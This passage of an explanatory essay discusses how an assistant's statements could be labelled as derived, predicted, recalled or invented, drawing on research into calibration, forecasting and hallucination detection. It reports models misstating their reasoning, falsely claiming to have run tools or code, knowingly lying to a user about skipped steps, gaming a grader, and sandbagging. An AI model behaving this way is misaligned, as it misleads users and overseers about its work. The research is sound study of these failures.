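3. That account may omit something that influenced the answer or describe steps the model did not take.
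4. Readers can't tell from the wording which accounts are accurate.
5. The label is therefore not reliable evidence of how the model reached the statement.

A log of tool calls can sometimes show that a model's account of its reasoning is false. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that included the cosine of 23423, it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. A log would have shown no calculator call.

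Developers can also change a premise or step and see whether the conclusion changes. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives an example in which the written reasoning adds 3 apples to 5 and gets 8. The researchers change this step to 5 + 7 = 12. The model is using the written step if it continues with 12, and bypassing it if it continues with 8 without comment. The model may also correct the step because it contradicts the question, which shows that the model read the step but not that it needed it.

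Such tests are easy to misread. *Interventional Grounding Audits* (Nakamura, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 50 logic puzzles with invented words, replacing a word in the premises with a new one and running each puzzle again. In 30 cases, a reasoning step cited a premise but its conclusion did not change. Nakamura calls these misrepresentations, which may be too harsh, because a conclusion can stay the same even when the model used the premise. For example, "Alex is a wumpus" and "Every wumpus is a tumpus" imply that Alex is a tumpus, and they still do if "wumpus" becomes "glumpus" in both. All the real dependencies that the test missed involved premises like "Alex is a wumpus".

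Models do give incomplete or false accounts of their reasoning, but the hint experiments can't show how often this happens in ordinary answers, because the researchers planted tempting hints and examined only the answers that changed. The argument that these accounts are unreliable is also weaker for long calculations, where the model probably needs its written steps, than for short inferences it can make without writing them out.

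### Checking the derivation instead

Readers may not need to know how a model reached a statement to check whether it is true. The school method of addition proves that 36 plus 59 is 95, even though Claude 3.5 Haiku apparently used another method. Anyone can check that a bridge opened in 1932 was about 94 years old in 2026. An assistant could therefore replace "inferred from" with "follows from" and show the premises and steps. This label doesn't describe what happened inside the model, and software can check it when the step is arithmetic.

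A reader can check only the premises that the assistant displays. The bridge's age is wrong if the council replaced the whole structure in 1960, but the subtraction doesn't show the premise that the original structure is still standing. Models don't reliably point out such gaps. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) tested reasoning models on questions that lacked a necessary premise. Most models' reasoning mentioned early on that the question might be unsolvable, but the models rarely declined to answer.

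A model can also choose a premise to fit the conclusion. In another version of the cosine problem, the researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku that someone had got 4 as the final answer. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards and gave the cosine as 0.8. The multiplication is correct, but the cosine of 23423 is about 0.76 in radians and 0.92 in degrees. A reader who checked only whether each step followed from the last would miss the error.

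Questions of judgment are even harder, because a model can give only true reasons and still leave out the reasons on the other side. For example, if a model says it chose a list of scientists to cover a range of fields, a reader may find this sensible and never learn why Einstein is missing. In such cases, a valid derivation is not enough, because the reader needs to know what influenced the answer.

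Long derivations are difficult to check even when nothing is hidden. In Young's experiment, median reasoning length ranged from 827 to 3,818 word pieces across models. If a derivation has 50 steps and each has an independent 99% chance of being sound, the chance that all are sound is 0.99^50, or about 61%. A reader who samples a few steps will probably miss a single bad one.

Another model can check the reasoning, but it may raise many false alarms. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports a test in which models reviewed their own earlier reasoning in a new session. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged all 13 answers in which people had confirmed a clearly illogical step, but it also flagged 40 of the other 56. About a quarter of its warnings were right, so a person would still have to review most of the answers. An assistant could show a summary of its reasoning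 to make checking easier, but the summary might leave out a premise that the conclusion needs.

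## Predicted: estimates and the confidence attached to them

The fourth sentence of the footbridge answer, "It should reopen by summer", also has premises, such as how long similar repairs have taken. Even if every premise is true, the bridge could stay shut until autumn. A prediction is based on a model of the world rather than a record of it. The model can be a formula, a rule of thumb or patterns that a neural network learned in training.

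Predictions can also be about the present. Suppose a surveyor measures heights of 48 and 56 metres at two points 100 metres apart, and a mapmaker wants to draw the 50-metre contour between them. If the ground rises evenly, the contour crosses 25 metres from the lower point. But nobody measured the ground there, and a ditch could put the line in the wrong place even though the arithmetic is right. Similarly, when a household doesn't return its census form, the census office may fill in the number of residents from similar households, a method called imputation, so the published total includes people nobody counted. The contour, the imputed figure and a fault line drawn under soil are all predictions, although geologists label the fault line "inferred" on their maps.

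Readers learn very little from the label "predicted" without a probability. It applies to a reopening date that is 55% likely and to one that is 95% likely, and a resident deciding whether to renew a bus pass would treat the two differently. For a quantity, readers need a range, because a predicted repair cost of £75,000 could mean £70,000 to £80,000 or £40,000 to £150,000.

### Calibration and the Brier score

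A forecaster is calibrated if events given an 80% chance happen 80% of the time. Suppose she makes ten forecasts at 80% and six come true. She was 20 percentage points too confident on those ten. This is only weak evidence that she is poorly calibrated, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get six or fewer right about 12% of the time.

Researchers often summarise such gaps as the expected calibration error. They group statements by stated confidence and, for each group, take the gap between the average confidence and the share of statements that proved true. They then average the gaps, weighted by group size. Here there is only one group, so the error is that group's gap, 0.20.

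The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better.

| Outcome | Forecasts | Squared error of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Came true | 6 | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Did not | 4 | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 | 2.56 |

The total is 2.80, so the score is 0.28. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and saying 60% would have scored 0.24. In general, if events happen with probability p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

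(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is smallest when q equals p, so she can't expect to improve her score by stating a probability she doesn't believe.

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Imagine 100 closed footbridges, of which 60 reopen on time, and two forecasters:

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 60% for all 100 | 90% for 50, 30% for the other 50 |
| Reopened on time | 60 of 100 | 45 of the first 50, 15 of the others |
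| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.81 |

Suppose a forecaster predicts whether bridges will reopen on time. If she always gives the base rate, the overall share that do, she is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which bridges will be late. Similarly, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that a model whose confidence always equals its overall accuracy has no calibration error, but is equally confident in its right and wrong answers.

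Models can also be overconfident about what they can solve. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. They excluded 13, mostly because someone had already solved them or the question was faulty. For the other 87, its average estimate was 61.7%, but it settled only nine (10.3%). Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than it would have got by estimating 50% for every conjecture.

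Even so, its AUROC was 0.714. It settled 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave a probability of at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use these probabilities to decide where to start, but not to estimate how many conjectures the model would settle. The ranking result is imprecise because there were only nine successes and some of them shared a proof strategy.

### How well AI systems forecast events

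The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which bots, programs built on language models, answer questions about coming events, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. On some of the questions, Metaculus compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters, whose forecasts it hides from the bots. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score per question for each season with a comparison:

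| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935), but that doesn't prove the teams were equal. For the spring result, which covered 99 questions, Metaculus calculated a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could have been somewhat better. Four of the ten individual professionals still beat every bot in summer, compared with nine in spring.

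On another test, ForecastBench, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute last collected human forecasts in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them, a method it acknowledges is becoming less reliable.

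The top-ranked systems do much more than a chat assistant answering in one go. The spring winner, GreeneiBot2, ran several kinds of news search in parallel and combined forecasts from repeated runs. Metaculus also entered simpler bots, which each gave a single model a news summary and a fixed prompt. Only one of these, based on GPT-5.1, reached the top 20. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems.

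He also lists conditional forecasts among the open problems. A resident might ask when the footbridge will reopen if the council approves the funding in March. If the council doesn't approve it, nobody can score the answer, so a good record on ordinary questions is only indirect evidence of accuracy on conditional ones.

### Confidence stated about facts

When an assistant answers "1932, and I'm 80% sure", it is recalling the year and predicting an 80% chance that the year is right. Researchers can score that prediction like any other forecast.

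ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and scored the confidence they stated. Some questions were almost impossible to know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Guessing among four options and saying 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and a person with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than guessing at 25%, the worst being Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. A Brier score also rewards getting more answers right, so it doesn't measure calibration alone.

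Newer models still differ widely. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), models had to name the author of a text and state their confidence:

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Accuracy when confidence was 25% or more | Wrong at 80% confidence or more, share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16.9% | 14.9% | 76.2% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 16.7% | 23.0% | 52.8% | 3.1% |
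| Gemini 4 Argon | 14.8% | 22.3% | 52.6% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.9% | 13.9% | 52.2% | 1.3% |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right 5% of the time, but its average confidence was 43%. Opus 5.5 was slightly underconfident overall and rarely made a confident mistake. The two Gemini models were overconfident overall and named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence about eight times as often as Opus 5.5 did.

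*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that models often stated 90–100% confidence and were right much less often than that. It also reports that models from six companies gave more than 80% confidence to 120 of 167 wrong answers. This second finding is weaker evidence and doesn't prove overconfidence alone, because a calibrated model that is nearly always 95% sure, and right 95% of the time, would also make nearly all its errors at 95% confidence.

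The confidence a model reports can also depend on how the request is worded. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions. The confidence given with each answer separated right from wrong very well, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, although each model made fewer than ten errors. When the researchers later asked about the same answers in different but equivalent words, the reported confidence crossed an 80% threshold for 4% to 9% of them. An assistant that displayed a warning below 80% would add or drop some warnings because of phrasing.

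### Whether "probably" has a stable meaning

Assistants express doubt in words more often than in numbers. People differ in how they read such words, but a model's hedges could still be informative if it used each one consistently. For example, a reader who knew that a model wrote "perhaps" when it was nearly certain could allow for that habit.

*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested this weaker condition on 13 models: three Gemini models, three sizes of GPT-5, five of Qwen3 and two Llama models. The models answered questions from 11 datasets that varied in subject, format and difficulty. Liu and Cohan instructed them to answer briefly and, when unsure, to use at most one hedge per sentence.

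To estimate a model's internal confidence in a sentence, the researchers had it answer the question several more times, then used another model to count how many of the new answers contradicted the sentence. If two in ten did, the confidence was 0.8. The value of a hedge is the average confidence of the sentences containing it. If a model used "probably" in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the value of "probably" for that model and dataset is 0.7. The researchers treated sentences without a hedge as having a special hedge.

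Liu and Cohan then calculated seven measures for each model.

| What the measure describes | Range across the 13 models |
|---|---|
| Average error when a hedge's value predicts confidence on new questions from the same dataset | 0.08 to 0.16 |
| The same error on a different dataset | 0.12 to 0.29 |
| Variation in one hedge's value between datasets, relative to its mean | 0.11 to 0.40 |
| Variation between different hedges within a dataset, relative to their mean | 0.08 to 0.29 |
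| Agreement between datasets on the order of the hedges (1 is perfect) | 0.32 to 0.90 |
| Correlation between hedge values and accuracy across datasets | 0.07 to 0.70 |
| Correlation between hedge values and how well the wording, as people read it, matches internal confidence | −0.66 to 0.68 |

The hedges' values were fairly stable within a dataset but varied between datasets, where GPT-5's average error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. The values also tended to be higher on datasets where the model was more accurate, so "probably" may reflect less confidence on a hard subject than on an easy one.

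Different hedges also had similar values. The variation between them was only 0.08 for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also had the smallest errors between datasets. These results are related because if all hedges have nearly the same value, that value is easy to predict but gives little information about a particular sentence.

The order of the hedges seemed more consistent, largely because the comparison included sentences without any hedge. Leaving these out reduced the agreement between datasets from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it hardly changed for Qwen3-1.7B. Most of the models therefore distinguished hedged from unhedged sentences better than they distinguished one hedge from another. A prompt telling models that they had good insight into their own uncertainty made the values of different hedges even more alike in all four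 models tested.

In this study, internal confidence means agreement among repeated answers, but a model can repeat the same mistake. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7's repeated answers to 48 difficult science questions had an average agreement of 0.94, but its most common answer was right only 58% of the time. Even a perfectly consistent "probably" might therefore indicate only how often a model gives the same answer.

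*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) compared hedges with correctness, using software trained to convert wording into a confidence score. On one set of factual questions, the wording of GPT-5-mini's ordinary answers separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.57. Telling the model to hedge when unsure raised this to 0.67, and asking it to state its confidence as a number gave 0.79. But the numbers had a higher calibration error, at 0.33 compared with 0.23 for the hedged wording.

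### Training models to state better confidence

The usual reward for training a reasoning model is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence it states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

c − (q − c)².

A wrong answer at 90% confidence earns −0.81, and a wrong answer at 20% earns −0.04. If the model states its confidence honestly, an answer with probability p of being right earns p² on average, so the answer most likely to be right earns the most. A deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated but earns 0. With a logarithmic penalty, however, an honest 50% answer earns about −0.19 on average, which is less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer, so the model could learn to be wrong on purpose.

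This training can only adjust confidence values that the model produces. Wang and colleagues found that three small models gave confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many were wrong. They therefore add a stage before the reward training. The model answers each question 50 times, and each response gets a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and its own result. If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, the target is 0.8 for a right response and 0.3 for a wrong one. The model then learns from an equal number of responses for each target value.

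In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a simple classifier to estimate, from a model's internal signals just before it answers, whether the answer will be right. They then replace the confidence stated in the model's own sample answers with these estimates and train a model on the edited answers. The classifier is good at identifying questions the model can answer, but much weaker at picking the right answer from several attempts at the same question.

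The table shows the calibration error before and after each change.

| Study and model | Comparison | Familiar kind of question | Other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary reward, then Brier penalty | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.46 → 0.21 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Brier penalty without, then with preparation | 0.14 → 0.09 | 0.31 → 0.18 |
| Xi and colleagues, Qwen3-14B | Original model, then retrained | 0.18 → 0.02 | 0.54 → 0.11 |

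The rows come from different tests, so they don't show which method is best. In each study, training helped on unfamiliar kinds of questions but left an average gap of 11 to 21 percentage points. The models are small, and an assistant receives many kinds of questions it was not trained on.

### What a confidence figure leaves out

Even a perfectly calibrated probability doesn't show what a claim rests on. Suppose an assistant tells the resident there is a 70% chance that the council has approved money for the footbridge, based on an undated forum post. It also gives a 70% chance that the repairs will take less than four months, which is a guess based on how long such work usually takes. She can check the first claim by finding out who wrote the post and when, or by looking for the council's decision. The second has no source to check, so she would do better to ask the contractor or look up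 how long similar repairs took.

The source also matters when she combines claims. Suppose the forum post says both that the council has approved the money and that it has hired a contractor, and the assistant gives each claim 70%. The chance that both are true is 49% if the claims are independent, but 70% if the post is either right about both or wrong about both. She can't tell from the two percentages which figure is closer, but she could if each claim had a label naming the post.

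## Recalled or invented: statements with no document behind them

Two sentences in the footbridge answer came from the model's weights alone. The model recalled the year, 1932, in one and invented the engineers Pell Orchard's discovery of corrosion in the other. It produced both in the same way, and software has no document to compare them with, so the boundary between recalled and invented is the hardest for a system to draw.

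The training data contained more about some subjects than others. Kalai and colleagues analysed how this affects errors on arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which a model can only memorise because they follow no pattern. Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears in many documents. Other people's birthdays appear once, perhaps in an obituary, or never. Building on an idea from Alan Turing, the share that appears exactly once is a good estimate of how much the data leave out. If 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training data, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

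### Invention, error, lying and fiction

An invention has neither a source nor adequate knowledge behind it. Other kinds of false statement have a different basis:

| Kind | Example | What the statement rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The model gives 1932 because web pages in its training data repeat a misprint. | A source that is wrong |
| Invention | The model names a firm that inspected the bridge. | Only the usual story of a bridge closure |
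| Lie | The model writes in its reasoning that it found no inspection report, then tells the resident there was one. | Nothing; the model has evidence against it |
| Requested fiction | A user asks for a story about a bridge, and the model makes up an inspector. | The user's request |

An invented statement can also be a lie, if the model has registered that it has no basis for it, but intent is difficult to prove. *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, AI Digest's study of AI agents in a long-running public experiment, reports that models occasionally write in their reasoning that they intend to lie and then do so. More often, they make false statements that happen to suit them. Intent matters to a developer trying to prevent such statements, but the resident mainly needs to know that the corrosion story has no basis.

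"Adequate" knowledge is a matter of degree. A model that would give 1932 in six attempts out of ten and other years in the rest has some knowledge of the date, but perhaps not enough. Any cut-off between recalled and invented is a choice, and for cases near it a confidence figure would be more informative than either label.

### Why models guess

To support their claim that grading rewards guessing, Kalai and colleagues looked at how ten well-known tests score the reply "I don't know". Nine gave it no credit. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which that reply may still score lower than a "fair" answer that contains invented details.

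A test can remove the incentive to guess by subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in advance. Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 75%, the penalty is 3 points. (Their paper prints 2, but the formula gives 3.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right then scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 60% chance scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. "I don't know" scores 0, so the model should give the first answer and withhold the second.

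When a test doesn't penalise errors, a model that makes more of them can score higher. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers almost everything and is wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often declines to answer and makes far fewer errors. In a 2026 article in *Nature*, Kalai and his co-authors propose "open rubric" versions of existing tests, which would state how they penalise errors. They focus on existing tests because special tests for hallucination rarely appear on leaderboards.

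Instructions can also encourage models to answer when they should decline. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), models had to record details about people from a text alone and choose "cannot determine" if the text didn't contain them. They supplied an unsupported occupation in 17.0% of cases. This rose to 29.3% when they were offered a financial reward for definite answers, and to 25.7% under a threat to remove the annotator for low accuracy. The threat also reduced how often GPT-5.6 Luna declined to state a person's gender, from 67.7% of cases to 49.8%.

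The text did not support the added facts, but they were almost always true because the models recognised well-known people and recalled their occupations rather than inventing them. A demand for accuracy can therefore make a model's account of its sources less honest while its answers stay correct. Hiding the names, or reminding the models that two people can share a name, made them follow the instructions again.

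Models may also invent things simply because they lack the knowledge, and Kalai and colleagues' analysis doesn't separate this cause from the incentive to guess. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes an experiment that would, by comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but the honest replies differ, so the comparison can show whether incentives affect what the model writes.

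Some researchers consider inventions inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues disagree, giving the example of a program that answers what it can from a database and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. It would never invent anything, although it would leave most questions unanswered. This is consistent with the proof, because a model can avoid inventing without always being right.

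### Can a system label its own inventions?

A sceptic could argue that it can't:

1. To label a statement "invented", a system must know that it is inventing.
2. If it knew that, it would not have asserted the statement as fact.
3. It therefore can't label any invention that it asserts.

"Know" here can only mean that the system has information that would distinguish the invention from a memory. The second premise assumes that a model acts on all such information. A model trained to guess may not, because its training rewards asserting an answer even when that information suggests the answer may be wrong.

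Halstead and Westover describe a direct counterexample, a conversation in which OpenAI's o3-mini had to factor 6,340,427 (1861 × 3407) by following set steps. According to the summary of its reasoning, the model recognised that it had skipped steps and then decided to tell the user that it hadn't. They chose this example because it was so blatant, but given the same prompt, the model often assured the user that it had skipped nothing, even though it consistently failed to find any factors.

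*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* provides broader evidence from two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The researchers took questions that a model had answered wrongly and asked them again in ten rewordings, with varied instructions and settings. They then sorted the questions by what happened:

| Result | No invitation to express doubt | One instruction invites "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
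| Right at least once | 62% | 64% |
| Never right, but expressed doubt at least once | 2% | 32% |
| Wrong every time, without any doubt | 36% | 4% |

For most of the wrong answers, the model could either produce the right one or express doubt when asked in another way. Inviting it to say "I don't know" moved nearly all of the persistent errors into the middle group. This is strong evidence against the second premise, but it doesn't give a reliable label, because one expression of doubt among many attempts was enough to count. The table also covers only questions the model first got wrong, so it doesn't show how often the same invitation would make a model doubt a correct answer.

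Kalai and colleagues prove a related result about models fresh from pre-training. They use a model's own probabilities to classify statements as valid or invalid, where half the statements are valid and half are random errors. The share of errors in what the model writes is at least about twice the share of statements it misclassifies, provided that possible errors greatly outnumber valid statements and the model is reasonably calibrated. A model that misclassifies 10% should therefore make errors in at least about 20% of its output. This is only a minimum, so a model that writes many errors may still be good at telling them from facts.

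The first premise fails if something other than the writing process supplies the label. This can be a second pass over the finished sentence, or a separate program with information the original model never had. Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models about his own life, so that he could check the answers himself, and then tested models as judges of those answers. Leading models identified the known hallucinations with an F1 of 0.93. Such a judge doesn't need access to the original model's internal state, but it detects false statements rather than invented ones, so it would miss an invention that happened to be true.

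If a model learns to decline whenever it detects that it lacks the knowledge to answer, its remaining inventions will be those it can't detect. A better model may therefore make fewer inventions, but they may be harder to label.

### Asking the same question several times

A model that remembers a date should give it repeatedly, while one that is guessing should give different dates. Researchers measure this with semantic entropy, which looks for disagreement in meaning and ignores differences in wording. The usual number of samples is five or ten, according to *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026). *HalluScan* (2026) describes the procedure:

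1. The model answers the question K times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. Another model compares the answers in pairs and groups two together if each implies the other.
3. The share of answers in each group becomes that group's probability, p.
4. The entropy is H = −Σ p log p, summed over the groups. Dividing it by log K gives a score from 0, for complete agreement, to 1, for no agreement.

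Suppose a model answers five times when asked about the age of the footbridge:

| Answer | Group |
|---|---|
| "1932." | A |
| "It opened in 1932." | A |
| "The bridge dates from 1932." | A |
| "1934." | B |
| "The early 1930s." | C |

The groups have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Using natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.31 + 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.95, and dividing by log 5 (1.61) gives a score of 0.59. If the model named a different firm each time someone asked who inspected the bridge, the score would be 1.

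The last answer in the table shows a weakness of the method. "The early 1930s" is compatible with 1932 but doesn't imply it, so it forms its own group. Grouping it with the first three would reduce the score to 0.31. A vague but correct answer can therefore make a memory look like a guess. The method also takes a lot of computation. Five answers form ten pairs, each pair must be compared in both directions, and an assistant would have to repeat this for every claim in a long answer.

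The method also misses mistakes that a model repeats, as Claude Opus 4.7 often did on difficult science questions.

### Reading the model's internal signals

A classifier can look for signs of invention inside the network while the model writes a single answer. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) describes a typical way to build one. For each word piece the model writes, software saves the activations of a middle layer, which are the numbers that layer passes on. Another model labels the complete answer as factual or not. The classifier learns from these labels which patterns of activations tend to accompany false answers, and once trained, it no longer needs the other model.

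This requires access to the model's internals, so only the developer can use it on a closed model such as Claude or Gemini. The judge that labels the classifier's training data marks answers as true or false, so a misprint that the model recalled accurately gets the same label as a fact it made up. *CrossHallu* (2026) tells its judge never to count "I don't know" as a hallucination, because a model that refuses to guess isn't fabricating anything. That is sensible, but if the training data contain many refusals, a classifier could score well partly by learning to distinguish refusals from answers.

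Other researchers look for signals inside a model that people can interpret. Lindsey and colleagues traced the computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found a pathway that made the model decline to answer by default. Signals for familiar names suppressed this pathway, so the model answered a question about Michael Jordan but declined one about Michael Batkin, a made-up name. When the researchers activated the signals for a known answer, the model claimed that Batkin played chess.

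Recognising a name is different from recalling a fact about the person or thing it refers to. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. His name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model apparently couldn't recall any of his papers. A label based on this signal would fail in the same way. It might catch an invention about an obscure footbridge but miss one about London's Tower Bridge.

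### Whether models can report these signals

If a network contains such signals, perhaps the model can report them. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites earlier evidence that larger models were reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and could evaluate their own answers. But in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, models from four families reported higher confidence in fabrications than in correct answers, with AUROCs of 0.28 to 0.36.

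A score below 0.5 is still informative. Reversing the reported confidence would give AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.72, so it did reflect something that separated fabrications from facts. But it would not be safe to reverse every assistant's confidence, because DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 were usually more confident in their correct answers in the trivia test described earlier.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether Claude models could notice changes to their own activations. He recorded the activation pattern for a concept, added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two models that did best, detected and identified the concept about 20% of the time.

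In another test, he inserted an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also added the word's pattern to the model's earlier activations, the model tended to accept the word as intended and make up a reason for it. This suggests that the model was checking something internal, not just whether the word fitted the conversation. Recognising an invented fact is much harder than recognising an intended word, because a model intends to write both its memories and its inventions.

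Other research gives further reason for caution about what models say about themselves. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) argues that such statements are generic. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) reports that when narrow training had made models behave badly in general, their self-descriptions could differ from their behaviour, depending on the subject of that training.

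### Searching the training data

The most direct way to show that a model could have recalled a statement is to trace it to the training data. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo models, which contains trillions of word pieces, and its tool OLMoTrace searches that data within seconds for exact matches to an answer. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't do this for the assistants most people use.

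Even with the data, a search can mislead in both directions. "Found corrosion in its main beams" might match a report about a different bridge, which would make an invention look like a memory. A fact the model did remember might have no match because the model learned it from differently worded text. If the name "Pell Orchard" appeared nowhere in the data, that would be better evidence of invention, since a model is unlikely to have learned about a firm that isn't in its data.

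### Errors that a model repeats

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* also tested how 14 existing methods handled different kinds of error. When the model was not invited to express doubt, the seven methods that rely on a measure of uncertainty missed 34% of persistent errors, which are those the model made in every rewording. When it was invited to, the model made far fewer persistent errors, but the methods missed 50% of them on average, with wide variation between methods.

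These methods also gave their highest average hallucination scores to the questions that a model had never answered correctly but had sometimes expressed doubt about. A detector can therefore do well in an overall evaluation by finding uncertainty that a model would have expressed if asked, while missing the errors that most need a label.

Among methods based on uncertainty, those that read internal signals did best, which makes sense because a persistent, confident error doesn't show in the wording or make samples disagree. These errors were harder to correct than to find. Methods that bring in outside information corrected about 20% of them, and the others corrected very few.

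Some persistent errors are recalled. If a model always gives 1932 because its training data repeat a misprint, "recalled" is the correct label for the year, and a detector that treats consistent answers as a sign of recall would label it correctly. The detector would be wrong when a model repeats an invention because one answer seems especially typical, such as 1 January for an unknown birthday. Researchers usually score detectors on whether answers are true, so their results don't show how often a detector would assign the right origin.

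### Training models to confess

OpenAI has trained a model to write a second output, called a confession, after its answer. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and still keep the reward it got by misbehaving. The confession lists what a good answer should have done, assesses whether the answer did it, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgments.

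In one experiment, the model had to write sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The grading model was bad at counting, and the model in training learned to exploit this by writing "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. As training continued, the grader got worse at spotting failures in the answers. The same grader judged the model's confessions, but their accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Barak and colleagues think this is because admitting a failure is easier than hiding it convincingly, and a grader can easily check a failure that the model has pointed out.

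The researchers later tested an improved version on kinds of misbehaviour that its training had not included. When the model had misbehaved, it more often confessed which requirement it had failed and less often said only that it was unsure. Results seemed to get worse after training on one test, which measured sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly. In most of these cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't admit that it was trying to avoid the consequences of a high score.

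The main limitation of confessions for invented facts is that models confess less reliably when they are confused than when they have misbehaved intentionally. A model that invents a plausible inspection report may have no sign that anything is wrong, whereas a model that cheats on a word count has evidence that it cheated. Confessions are therefore likely to work better for faked effort than for invented facts.

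*Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to admit factual errors more directly. Each training conversation contained a high-school-level question, an answer and a follow-up, such as whether the previous response was true, which the model learned to answer honestly. The 770 conversations used 385 questions, each once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. A capable model can probably answer most questions at this level, so the training teaches it to admit errors it can recognise, but may not help with facts it never learned.

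In a follow-up, Chaurasia, Tan and Li report that after this training, models made more factual mistakes on questions similar to those in the training data. One possible reason is that half of the training conversations begin with a false answer, which the model may learn to imitate.

### Actions that never happened

Models also claim to have done things they haven't. In 2025 the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code that it had no way to run. A model may make such claims without intending to deceive. A person given the same task would probably run the code and mention it, and the training data contain many accounts by people who did.

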